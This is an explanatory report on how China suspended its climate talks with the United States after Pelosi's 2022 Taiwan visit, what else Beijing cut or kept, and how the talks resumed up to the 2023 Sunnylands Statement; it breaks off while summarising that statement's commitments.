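# US–China climate talks under Taiwan tensions, and what they suggest for talks on AI risk

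## What was the US–China climate channel, and why could Taiwan disrupt it?

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own territory. Three days later China responded by suspending its climate talks with the United States, the last of eight cancellations and suspensions listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The talks resumed in stages, and in November 2023 the two countries' climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, met at the Sunnylands estate in California. There the two countries agreed on the Sunnylands Statement (U.S. and China, 2023), recommitting to the climate agreements they had made before the suspension.

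The climate channel was the series of regular official climate talks that Kerry and Xie led from 2021 to early 2024. The talks covered methane, power grids and coal, and had nothing to do with Taiwan. To explain the freeze, the suspension of these talks that began on 5 August 2022, we need to know what the two governments gained from them and why Beijing treats one politician's trip to Taipei as damage to the whole relationship.

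### Why the two largest emitters negotiate with each other

The atmosphere is a global commons. All states use it, none can keep others out, and each can damage it for the rest, which seems to call for a treaty among all of them. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has been that treaty since 1992, but it was only a framework, and in 1995 its 195 member countries began trying to agree on something more concrete. Todd Stern, the chief US climate negotiator under President Obama, recalls "various disappointments along the way" in an interview in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*. One was the Copenhagen summit of 2009. China was by then the largest emitter and was reluctant to accept anything that might slow its growth.

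A deal between Washington and Beijing offered a way round this, partly because the two countries emitted so much. China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) put China at 29 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions, the United States at 16 and the European Union at 11. The White House fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, gives a lower figure of "over one third" for the two together. The higher numbers probably count carbon dioxide alone. By either count, no other two governments could settle as large a share of the problem between themselves. They also stood on opposite sides of the main divide in the UN talks, between developed and developing countries, so terms acceptable to both had some chance of being acceptable to others.

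The two governments set up a joint Climate Change Working Group in 2013. John Kerry, then secretary of state, launched it with Yang Jiechi, a Chinese state councillor, according to US officials cited by The Irrawaddy. Negotiators worked quietly for nine months, during which Obama wrote to President Xi Jinping to propose a joint approach (Landler, New York Times, 2014). The two presidents announced the result in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its net emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025, roughly doubling the pace of its reductions. China would peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, the first time it had agreed to any peak, and raise the non-fossil share of its energy to about 20 percent by then. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (White House, 2014), both presidents also pledged to work for a global agreement "with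 legal force" at the Paris conference a year later.

Stern calls the announcement the single most important event that pushed the 2015 Paris Agreement forward. He says other governments had not known about the talks, and that seeing the two presidents together made them begin to believe a global deal was possible; by the time they reached Paris, over 180 had put forward their own targets. Stern negotiated the announcement, so his assessment deserves somewhat less weight. Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN side of the negotiations and worked for neither government, is a more independent source. Chris Megerian and Seth Borenstein report her account in a January 2024 Associated Press article carried by Newsday. A month after the Beijing announcement, negotiators in Lima were stuck on the groundwork for Paris. Xie came to Figueres's office at three in the morning and urged her to use the US–China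 agreement to break the deadlock, and after two hours of shuttling between the two delegations she had a deal. Her account supports the judgement in *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration* (Wang and Woodroofe, 2021) that the Obama-era joint statements were "instrumental" in securing Paris.

Domestic politics also mattered. Severe smog in Chinese cities was causing the leadership political trouble, and Wang and Bland's *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* describes the 2014 statement as a chance for China to show off air-pollution reforms it was already making. The talks seem to have worked best where each side was asked for something it had domestic reasons to want.

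The high point came in September 2016, when the two countries jointly submitted their formal documents for joining the Paris Agreement, and the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) described climate as a "central pillar" of the relationship. Two months later Donald Trump won the US presidential election. He took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Kerry and Xie left government, and the channel lapsed for four years. That first interruption resulted from the US election, and Taiwan played no part in it.

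### Kerry, Xie and the restart of 2021

When Joe Biden defeated Trump in 2020, he made Kerry his special envoy for climate, and Xi called Xie out of retirement to be Kerry's counterpart. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that Xie had privately told Kerry he would have stayed retired if Biden had not wanted Kerry back. The two had known each other for at least a decade. Newsday says they met in 2009, when Kerry, as chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, went to Beijing ahead of the Copenhagen summit, while Xie says "over 20 years" in China Daily's *Superstar climate diplomat leaves center stage*. They had met each other's families and argued through a series of UN summits. Figueres struggled to think of a recent parallel for their rapport. But John Podesta, who later took over the American side of the talks, said, "You could only take a personal relationship so far."

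In April 2021 Kerry became the first Biden administration official to visit China, as DW's *US, China commit to climate cooperation* (2021) noted. After two days of talks in Shanghai, he and Xie released the *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021). In this short document, both countries said they would write long-term carbon-neutrality strategies by the UN summit in Glasgow that November (COP 26), steer investment towards low-carbon energy in developing countries, and phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases used in cooling. They also agreed to keep discussing subjects including farming, buildings, shipping, methane and coal.

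Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation* describes a "frosty first week" between the two countries at the Glasgow summit. Then on 10 November 2021 they surprised the conference with the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). The declaration was most specific about methane. The two sides planned to meet in the first half of 2022 to discuss measuring and reducing it, and China was to draw up a national methane plan before the next UN summit, COP 27, in November 2022. China also repeated that it would phase down coal consumption during its five-year plan for 2026–2030. The two governments promised a standing body, the Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, which would "meet regularly", bring in experts from inside and outside government, and review how far each side had carried out both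 of the year's agreements.

PolicyCN fairly judged at the time that the declaration had few new concrete details. The working group was probably the most valuable item, since it could have kept the channel going without the two envoys, who were both in their seventies. But the two countries said only that they "intend" to establish it, the verb they used almost everywhere in the declaration, and the Sunnylands Statement put the group into operation only two years later. The channel China suspended in August 2022 was therefore still largely a relationship between the envoys and their staffs. It rested on joint statements rather than a treaty, so either government could leave without breaking any law.

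The two governments had also not agreed on whether climate talks could be kept separate from their other disputes. Kerry wanted both sides to treat climate as a "standalone issue", an idea Beijing dismissed early in 2021. When Beijing signed the Shanghai statement about three months later, The China Project's *U.S. and China commit to 'taking enhanced climate actions'* reported that it now appeared to accept Kerry's proposition. PolicyCN read the Glasgow declaration the same way. Neither the statement nor the declaration mentions the question, so observers were inferring Beijing's consent from its signature. They did so even though China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told Kerry between the two signings that an oasis of climate cooperation could not survive in a desert.

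### What the Taiwan dispute is about

Taiwan has 23.2 million people, an elected government and its own armed forces. The Qing Empire ceded it to Japan in 1895, and in 1945, after Japan's defeat, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took control of it. In 1949 the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic, and the defeated government retreated to the island. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan, but its leaders are determined to take control of it, preferably by peaceful means, though Xi has said that China "will never promise to renounce the use of force". This history, and most of what follows on American policy, comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

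Until the end of 1978, Washington recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it switched its recognition to Beijing, and the two sides still argue over the terms of that switch. Beijing's "one-China principle" is that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. Under its own "one-China policy", Washington accepts that the People's Republic is China's sole legal government but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. American officials chose that verb carefully, because to acknowledge a position is only to take note of it. In 1982 President Reagan sent Taipei an assurance that the United States had not agreed to take any position on Taiwan's sovereignty. Washington had also promised, in a statement issued shortly before the switch, that its dealings with the island would continue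 "without official government representation". It runs them through a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, which does most of the work of an embassy.

Congress also passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States is to supply Taiwan with the weapons it needs to defend itself and maintain its own capacity to resist any use of force against the island. The Act leaves open whether American forces would fight, an omission usually called "strategic ambiguity". Public opinion in Taiwan evidently reflects this ambiguity. In polls over the past five years, about half of respondents expected the United States to send troops after a Chinese invasion and about half did not (Wu and Lai, 2026, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*).

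Arms sales are the most tangible result of the Taiwan Relations Act. Between 2015 and 2025, US administrations notified Congress of more than $28 billion in weapons sales to Taiwan, according to a Congressional Research Service figure reported by the Taipei Times (2025). In December 2025 the second Trump administration announced the largest package so far, worth $11 billion. Trump then held back a further $14 billion, calling it "a very good negotiating chip", and in November 2026 Taiwan's deputy foreign minister still said the timing was up to Trump (NDTV, *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*). Beijing objects to both the sales and the Act. The day after Pelosi landed, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying called the Act "unilaterally concocted" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022*). Beijing holds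 that the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1978 and 1982 bind the United States, and that a domestic statute cannot weaken those commitments.

A visit involves no weapons, so China bases its objection on the American promise to keep relations with Taiwan unofficial. The foreign ministry argued in a statement reported by China Daily (2022) that because Pelosi was a leader of the US Congress, her presence in Taipei for any reason upgraded official exchanges with the island. A Chinese embassy text in the Cyprus Mail (2022) addresses the objection that Congress does not conduct American foreign policy. It says that the commitment binds the legislature and the courts as much as the administration, and that the Speaker is second in the line of succession to the presidency. US officials answered that the trip fell within "the historical norm" and did not change the one-China policy. The two sides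 disagree about whether a legislator travelling on her own decision counts as official representation, and the wording of the American promise does not settle that. Hua blamed the administration either way, saying it should have reined Pelosi in and had "connived" instead.

The link between Taiwan and the climate talks lies in the ministry's statement of 2 August that the visit had "a severe impact on the political foundation of China-US relations". Beijing regards the one-China principle as the condition on which it agreed to have relations with Washington at all. If that is right, a breach of it puts every kind of cooperation in question, including cooperation unrelated to Taiwan. On this reasoning, China could retaliate in any area but did not have to, so stopping the climate talks was a choice. China routinely protests against Taiwan's foreign contacts without suspending much, and OPB's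 *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) described its response this time, which included missiles fired over the island, as unusually strong.

### Linkage, insulation and Track II

Students of diplomacy call such a choice issue linkage, meaning that a government makes its conduct on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. The opposite is insulation, which means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on another. Kerry was asking for insulation when he called climate a standalone issue.

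When governments stop talking officially, experts and former officials may still meet unofficially, without authority to negotiate. These meetings are known as Track II. Stern and Xie used them alongside official meetings before Paris, and each side invited people from both countries. Around the start of Trump's second term, Stern expected climate cooperation to continue through Track II and between states, provinces and cities, "but not the same as before".

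## What did Beijing cut off in August 2022, and what did it leave running?

### From the first reports to the announcement

On 19 July 2022 the Financial Times reported that Pelosi would lead a delegation to Taipei in August. It would be the first such trip in 25 years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nancy Pelosi to Visit Taiwan Despite China Warnings, FT Reports* (2022). She had called off a trip in April after catching Covid-19. Also on 19 July, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said Beijing firmly opposed any official contact between the United States and Taiwan, according to CGTN's *China warns of consequences if U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan* (2022). A week later Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying, "We are getting seriously prepared."

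The Financial Times's sources described the Biden administration as divided over Nancy Pelosi's planned trip to Taiwan. On 20 July Biden told reporters that "the military thinks it's not a good idea right now" (Kim, *Military thinks Pelosi Taiwan trip ‘not a good idea,’ Biden says*, 2022).

Biden and Xi spoke by telephone for more than two hours on 28 July. According to a senior US official in the White House's *Background Press Call on President Biden’s Call with President Xi Jinping* (2022), they discussed working together, particularly on climate change, health security and counternarcotics, and told their teams to follow up. They also discussed Taiwan at length. Beijing's account of the Taiwan discussion, quoted in Axios' *Xi warns Biden not to "play with fire" on Taiwan* (2022), included the warning that "those who play with fire will perish by it". A reporter asked the US official whether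 work on climate could go forward while tensions over Taiwan were so high. The official answered that responsible nations manage their differences and find ways to work together, but declined to characterise Beijing's view. Eight days after the call, China suspended cooperation on climate and narcotics, two of the three subjects the official had listed.

The administration maintained throughout that it could not stop a Speaker from travelling. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, explained this position at the White House on 1 August (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022). He said that Congress is an independent branch of government, that its members decide for themselves where to go, and that Biden had told Xi so on the call. He pointed out that an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had visited Taiwan in 1997 without incident. National security officials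 had briefed Pelosi and her staff, but Biden had not spoken to her about the trip. When reporters asked why the White House would not say it disagreed with the trip, Kirby replied that it was not the White House's place to approve or disapprove.

We can be fairly confident that Biden had no power to forbid the visit. It is much less clear that he could not have talked Pelosi out of it, because he apparently never tried in person. Beijing had some grounds for scepticism, since Pelosi belonged to the president's party and Kirby confirmed that Speakers typically fly on US military aircraft. But Pelosi, whose decision led to the suspension of the climate talks, had no part in them and did not answer to the president, so no American climate negotiator could have promised Beijing that such a visit would not happen.

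Kirby also forecast that China might respond with missiles near Taiwan, aircraft and ships crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and well-publicised exercises. He thought there might be diplomatic and economic measures too, but his only example was further Chinese legal claims over the strait. According to China Daily, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington later said that China had told the United States "well in advance" to expect "major disruptions to China-US exchange and cooperation". That wording is broad enough to include climate, but does not mention it.

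Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August and left the next day, after calling the American commitment to democracy there "iron-clad" (PBS NewsHour, *White House holds news briefing as Nancy Pelosi concludes her Taiwan visit*, 2022). On 4 August China began live-fire exercises around the island. The White House estimated that it fired 11 ballistic missiles that day, which landed north-east, east and south-east of Taiwan. Japan's defence minister said five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*, 2022). The White House summoned the Chinese ambassador that evening to protest. On 5 August Beijing imposed mainly symbolic sanctions on Pelosi and her family, and its foreign ministry published the countermeasures.

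### The eight countermeasures

The announcement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was two sentences and a numbered list. The table uses the ministry's order and verbs.

| No. | What China cut | Ministry's verb | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theater Commanders Talk | Cancelled | Calls between the two militaries' regional commanders |
| 2 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | Working meetings between the two defence departments |
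| 3 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Cancelled | Military safety at sea |
| 4 | Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Returning Chinese nationals who had entered the United States illegally |
| 5 | Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Help with criminal investigations |
| 6 | Action against transnational crimes | Suspended | Joint work on cross-border crime |
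| 7 | Counternarcotics | Suspended | For Washington, chiefly fentanyl and the ingredients for it that come from China |
| 8 | Talks on climate change | Suspended | The Kerry–Xie channel, including the new working group |

China thus cancelled three military meetings and suspended five areas of civilian cooperation. The choice of verb is a weak clue to how long the ministry meant each cut to last, because one normally cancels a meeting and suspends an activity. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) prints the Chinese original beside a translation. The three cancelled items in it are all particular events (a telephone call, a working meeting and a meeting of the maritime safety mechanism), while the suspended items are continuing activities. The Diplomat may therefore have put too much weight on the verbs when it read "suspended" as a sign that the climate cut might be temporary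 and "canceling" as the more dangerous step. The ministry set no end date for any of the eight cuts and named no condition for reversing them.

The military cuts were also narrower than they looked. Kirby said on 5 August that the cancellations did not rule out conversations between senior officers, or even contact "at the tactical level", according to Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). He had an interest in calming tensions, but he also conceded that China had closed some channels and left others open.

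Some of the less noticed items on Beijing's list mattered a lot to Washington. US officials had complained for years that China barred some American citizens from leaving the country. Beijing let two of them go home in September 2021 and another in November, and a State Department official said then that China had become more willing to discuss such cases at the working level. The Diplomat expected the suspension of legal cooperation to stop that progress.

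### What the climate suspension stopped

The suspension prevented the first official meeting of the working group that the two countries had promised at Glasgow. After months of preparation, officials and experts were due to meet in September 2022, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*. They may never have fixed a date. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, a think tank, who had lobbied for the group, said only that the meeting was "quite imminent" and would "probably" have come in September. He added that people had been wondering why nothing had happened in the nine months since Glasgow.

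Climate Home's sources expected the agenda to include methane, clean electricity, forests and climate action by cities. They described the first three as American priorities and the fourth as a Chinese one. Kerry and Xie would have overseen the group while technical specialists led each stream of work. Woodroofe thought the group's main attraction was this format, because specialists comparing ways to cut methane or speed up electric vehicle sales could show each side concretely what it gained from cooperating.

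Joint work on methane also stopped. Twelve days before COP27, Kerry said at the Council on Foreign Relations event *COP27 and International Climate Action* (2022) that the United States had wanted to work with China on its promised methane plan in the months before the summit but had lost the chance. He told the Financial Times, in an interview republished by Inside Climate News as *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*, that the two countries had also been working together on deforestation and on phasing out coal faster. Xie likewise told China Daily that the two countries had been about to start implementing their two joint statements of 2021 when Pelosi's visit forced China to suspend the talks.

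China's suspension of climate talks did not cover either country's domestic climate policy, and specialists disagreed about how much the loss of the talks mattered. Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia expected "more turbulent politics" at COP27. Alex Hacbarth of E3G, a climate think tank, thought both countries would keep acting at home because it was in their interest.

### Kerry's reply and the contacts that continued

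On the day of the announcement, Kerry called the decision "disappointing and misguided". In a statement quoted by E&E News, he argued that the climate crisis is "not a bilateral issue". He said that suspending cooperation "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world", and developing countries most of all. Other US officials soon made the same argument, including Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's policy in the region. A week later, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell* (2022), he added that China, the world's largest emitter, was refusing to take part in necessary work.

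The Chinese embassy replied that the United States "cannot represent the whole world" and that China would continue to take part in multilateral climate work. Xie told Hou, in *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says* (2022), that the United States was "fully responsible" for the halt. He said it had repudiated the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, and emitted more over its history than any other country. He also said that developed countries had not delivered the $100 billion a year in climate finance they had promised by 2020, and that Washington had sanctioned Chinese solar companies in 2021 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang.

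Several of these complaints are fair, but they do not explain the suspension. All of them date from 2021 or earlier, and Xie had negotiated two joint statements with Kerry in 2021. The only new grievance was Taiwan. The embassy's point is a better reply to Kerry, because a country can leave bilateral talks and still do its part in the UN process. But earlier agreements between the two governments had helped that process, so suspending their talks could hurt other countries too.

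Kerry also claimed in October that Xi had agreed with Biden, in their first conversation, that climate should be kept separate from the two countries' differences. If so, China broke an understanding between the presidents. But this is Kerry's account alone, and it is hard to reconcile with Wang Yi's "oasis" warning to him that climate cooperation could not last if the wider relationship was bad.

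The two envoys kept in touch privately. Kerry told the Financial Times at the end of August that he and Xie were "solid friends" and that the order to suspend had come "from the highest level" in China. In October he said they had exchanged "a few messages" about how to resume. Some of Kerry's earlier messages had gone unanswered, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Air Freight News. In the same story, Xie put the total at eight emails over the suspension. Neither man could restart the talks. Kerry said "we are in limbo" until a decision came from "one person", and agreed when his interviewer named Xi Jinping.

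Unofficial meetings continued too, although an analyst quoted by S&P Global had feared that even exchanges with Chinese state-owned companies, research institutes and industry associations might pause. In October, Kerry's interviewer referred to recent Track II talks and to "track 1.5" talks, in which officials join the outside experts. Asked what message they had brought back, Kerry said that the Chinese side was pushing back against the administration's tougher policies and against being "called out" on its behaviour. By the autumn, Beijing seems to have been objecting to more than the visit.

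### What Beijing left running

China did not suspend its economic and trade talks with the United States. Knickmeyer and her colleagues at the Associated Press noted this on the day of the cutoff, adding that Beijing hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice Premier Liu He had met virtually on 4 July, and US officials expected economic discussions to continue. Beijing did use economic pressure that month, but Campbell described it as directed at Taiwan.

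China also stayed in climate meetings that included other countries. Xie said that under the climate treaties China was in close communication with the European Union, the main groups of developing countries and the United States. He could still deal with American officials inside the UN process while the direct talks were suspended. Business Standard's *US, China meet for climate talks* reported that he and Kerry met unofficially at COP27 in November.

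Contact between the presidents also continued. On 28 July, Biden and Xi had asked their staffs to arrange a meeting in person. A reporter raised this on 12 August, citing news that Chinese officials were planning for Xi to travel to the G20 summit in Bali. Campbell confirmed the arrangement and gave no sign that China had withdrawn from it.

The clearest case came on 26 August, three weeks after the countermeasures, when the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2022), announced that it had signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities had obstructed its inspections of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. These firms audit Chinese companies whose shares trade in the United States, and American investors rely on their work.

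Congress had given Beijing a strong reason to change its mind. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the PCAOB decides each year whether Chinese authorities have prevented it from inspecting these audit firms completely. If it finds obstruction three years in a row, the companies those firms audit face a ban on trading in US markets. The PCAOB had made its first such finding in 2021, so two more consecutive findings would trigger the ban. Roughly 200 China-based issuers were at risk, according to Mondaq's *US and China Reach Agreement to Audit Chinese Companies*.

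On paper, China conceded a great deal. The PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. In its *Fact Sheet* (2022), the regulator called this its most detailed agreement with China so far. The August agreement gave Chinese companies a workable way to avoid the ban, but it did not by itself secure any company's listing in New York. Erica Williams, who chaired the board, called it a first step and said the real test was whether her inspectors would get the promised access. She wanted them ready to be on site by mid-September, ahead of a new decision due by the end of the year.

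### What the selection suggests

The ministry gave no reason for choosing these eight items, so any account of its thinking is inference. The most natural account starts from The Diplomat's observation that Beijing cut subjects the Biden administration cared about most and spared trade, which was arguably Beijing's own top priority. The audit agreement strengthens this reading considerably, because Beijing began new cooperation with a US agency that same month in an area where refusing would have hurt Chinese companies. Stopping the climate talks carried no comparable penalty, since they rested on joint statements and most of the working group's expected agenda had come from the American side.

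There are at least two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The audit agreement was subject to a legal timetable and handled by different Chinese agencies, so its timing may reflect negotiations that were already nearly finished more than a deliberate decision to spare finance. The explanation also doesn't fit the military meetings well, because they exist partly to stop an accident from becoming a war, which is as much in China's interest as in America's, and China cancelled them while its forces were exercising around Taiwan.

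Habit is probably a better explanation for those three. In 2010, after the Obama administration's first arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing broke off all military contacts and cancelled a visit by the defence secretary, Robert Gates. He did not get to China until January 2011. Gates complained that the "military-to-military arena" was the only one in which progress on security was being "held hostage". In 2022 China responded the same way, but also cut off five areas of civilian cooperation, including climate.

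## How did the climate talks resume between August 2022 and Sunnylands?

### From COP27 to Bali

Kerry and Xie were talking in person again about three months after the suspension. Bearak and Friedman (2022) reported in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* that by 9 November 2022 the two had met at least three times at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, at the edge of the main hall and in a nearby VIP room. Kerry called these "informal talks" and added, "I stand ready to negotiate," but Xie was evidently not yet free to do so.

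That changed after 14 November, when Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, before the G20 summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) says the presidents agreed to "empower key senior officials" to keep communicating and to deepen their work on climate, debt relief, health and food security. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022) describes a narrower agreement on climate, to "jointly work for the success" of COP27. Neither government explicitly announced that the climate talks would resume. The next day, S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) reported that China had yet to resume them outside the summit.

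On 15 November 2022, Kerry and Xie met for about 45 minutes at the Chinese delegation's offices (Jordans, Chan and Borenstein, *Envoys from the U.S. and China, the world's top polluters, meet*, 2022). On 16 November, CNN (2022) asked Kerry whether formal talks had resumed, and he answered, "Yes, we are talking." The following evening the two met for at least two and a half hours, shortly before Kerry tested positive for Covid-19 (Bloomberg, *China, US Resume Climate Work in Latest Sign of Better Relations*). On 19 November, Xie told reporters that the two sides would hold more formal talks after the summit, some of them in person (AFP, *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks*, 2022).

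The talks restarted even though the two countries were no closer on the main dispute at COP27, which was over who should pay for climate damage in poor countries. Xie said paying was an obligation of developed countries, while American officials wanted China to contribute.

### A balloon, an illness and a meeting in California

Kerry and Xie held a virtual meeting in January 2023, which the South China Morning Post treats as the real resumption of the talks, but the new momentum did not last. The presidents had also agreed in Bali that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit China. On 2 February the US Department of Defense announced that it had detected a Chinese surveillance balloon over Montana, where many American nuclear missiles are based. Levine and Freeman recount in *After Beijing's Balloon, What's Next for U.S.-China Ties?* that China expressed regret and said winds had blown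 a mainly meteorological balloon off course. Blinken postponed his trip on 3 February, hours before he was due to leave (DW, *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon*, 2023), and the US Air Force shot the balloon down the next day.

This time Washington called off the meeting, and Beijing did not suspend the climate talks again. They still went quiet, partly because Xie was ill. About a month after COP27, he had what Kerry described as "something of a stroke". It incapacitated him for weeks, and by the spring he had still not been able to travel abroad, according to Changemakr's *Climate weekly US China talks stall but survive*. No working group was operating, so the talks could stall without anyone deciding to stop them.

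In April Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, in California. The event that led to the freeze had also brought together a Speaker and Tsai, but this time Xie invited Kerry to China later in the month. The invitation came in a virtual conversation around a US-hosted climate meeting of major economies, according to Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks*. The location may explain the difference, because Beijing's complaint in 2022 was that a Speaker had gone to Taipei, which McCarthy had not done.

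Kerry hoped the discussions would bring the two countries back to "where we were two years ago". He also thought the United States could help with China's overdue methane strategy (Reuters' *US climate envoy John Kerry says China has invited him for talks*).

### Kerry in Beijing, July 2023

Blinken eventually made his trip, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed, and both raised climate. Kerry arrived on 16 July, the third senior American to visit Beijing in a few weeks, according to E3G's *US climate envoy Kerry to meet Chinese counterpart Xie Zhenhua* (2023). He met Premier Li Qiang, Vice President Han Zheng and Wang Yi, and negotiated at length with Xie.

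Xi did not receive Kerry. On 18 July, while Kerry was in Beijing, Chinese media reported Xi's speech to a national conference on environmental protection. Xi called China's commitment to peaking emissions by 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality by 2060 "unwavering", but said the path and pace "should and must be determined by ourselves, and will never be influenced by others" (Gan, in *Xi says China will follow its own carbon reduction path*). Kerry replied that the United States was not "dictating anything to anybody" and that none of the officials he had met had raised such a concern.

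Xi's speech need not have been a rebuff, because it ruled out concessions under American pressure but left room for promises that China could present as its own. *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the speech as China's consistent position and probably also a response to Kerry's calls for bolder commitments. Kate Logan of the Asia Society told Carbon Brief, for its *China Briefing 27 July 2023*, that China would not want to appear to be acting under pressure, but that new joint action could still serve as an "olive branch".

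Wang Yi was more direct about Taiwan. He told Kerry that climate cooperation could not be "separated from the overall environment of China-U.S. relations" and that he hoped Washington would "properly handle the Taiwan question", according to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The next day Kerry again argued, this time to Han, that climate talks should be kept separate from other disputes, but China had resumed the talks without accepting that argument.

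Kerry's July 2023 trip to Beijing produced no joint statement, no commitment to start the climate working group and no progress on methane or coal (Asia Society's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*). Kerry had kept expectations low, telling reporters he came "to unstick what has been stuck for almost a year" (quoted in Catenacci 2023). Hultman, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *U.S.-China climate meeting outcome in Beijing, July 2023*, were more encouraged, noting that the two sides had agreed to meet at least twice more before COP28, the UN summit due in Dubai that November. Kerry had also named three subjects for further work: running power grids with a large share of renewables, emissions plans that cover every greenhouse gas, and COP28 itself. Much of the Sunnylands Statement, issued four months later, covers emissions plans and COP28, so the July talks probably achieved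 more than the lack of an announcement suggested.

Taiwan's vice-president, Lai Ching-te, also passed through the United States in August, but the climate talks continued. According to the Taipei Times, Xie said in late September that he and Kerry were holding a video conference every two weeks.

### Sunnylands and Woodside

Officially, the envoys met at Sunnylands from 4 to 7 November, but the Taipei Times reported that the talks ran to a fifth day. It said they ended without a public breakthrough, although the American side spoke of "common ground". On 7 November China released its methane plan, a year late. The agriculture and energy ministries had resisted the plan because they were worried about rice fields and coal mines. The published version set broad goals but no reduction targets.

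The two governments released the Sunnylands Statement on 14 November. The next day Biden and Xi held a four-hour summit at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. Wang Yi listed the statement among more than 20 results of the summit and said the two sides had delivered some of them beforehand (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023)). According to the Sunnylands estate, the negotiators reached agreement when their talks concluded. If so, the governments probably held the text for a week so that it would appear with the summit.

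At Woodside, the presidents welcomed the envoys' work and agreed to restore several other channels China had cut in 2022. They also agreed to open government talks on AI.

### What the Sunnylands Statement committed each side to

The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) has 25 numbered points. Some commit the two countries much more firmly than others, and the verbs are the best guide to how firm each point is.

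Both countries supported the G20's aim of tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, but neither accepted a national share of that increase. They said they "intend" to speed up renewables at home so that these replace coal, oil and gas generation faster. They also "anticipate" a meaningful absolute fall in power-sector emissions during the 2020s, once those emissions have peaked. This mattered most for China, which had pledged only that its national emissions would peak by 2030. A fall in power-sector emissions before then would mean that sector had peaked earlier. But the two countries forecast this fall rather than promising it, and they gave no size or starting date.

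The language on methane and other gases was firmer. Each country "will" carry out its national methane plan, and the two agreed to begin technical cooperation on methane immediately. They would use that work to develop "methane reduction actions/targets" for 2035, wording that lets either country offer actions without a target. They also promised to cooperate on nitrous oxide, work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, and apply ambitious efficiency standards to all the cooling equipment they manufacture.

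Probably the most valuable promise Kerry and Xie made was that both countries' next climate targets, for 2035, "will be economy-wide, include all greenhouse gases". Under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own targets, known as nationally determined contributions or NDCs. China's existing pledge did not cover methane, which left out 20 percent of the country's emissions by the Taipei Times's estimate. The promise closed that gap, but each government would still set the level of its targets, subject to a general commitment that they would reflect the Paris temperature goals.

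In one of the document's few new numerical goals, each country aimed to advance at least five large cooperative carbon capture projects by 2030. These projects trap carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and then use or store it.

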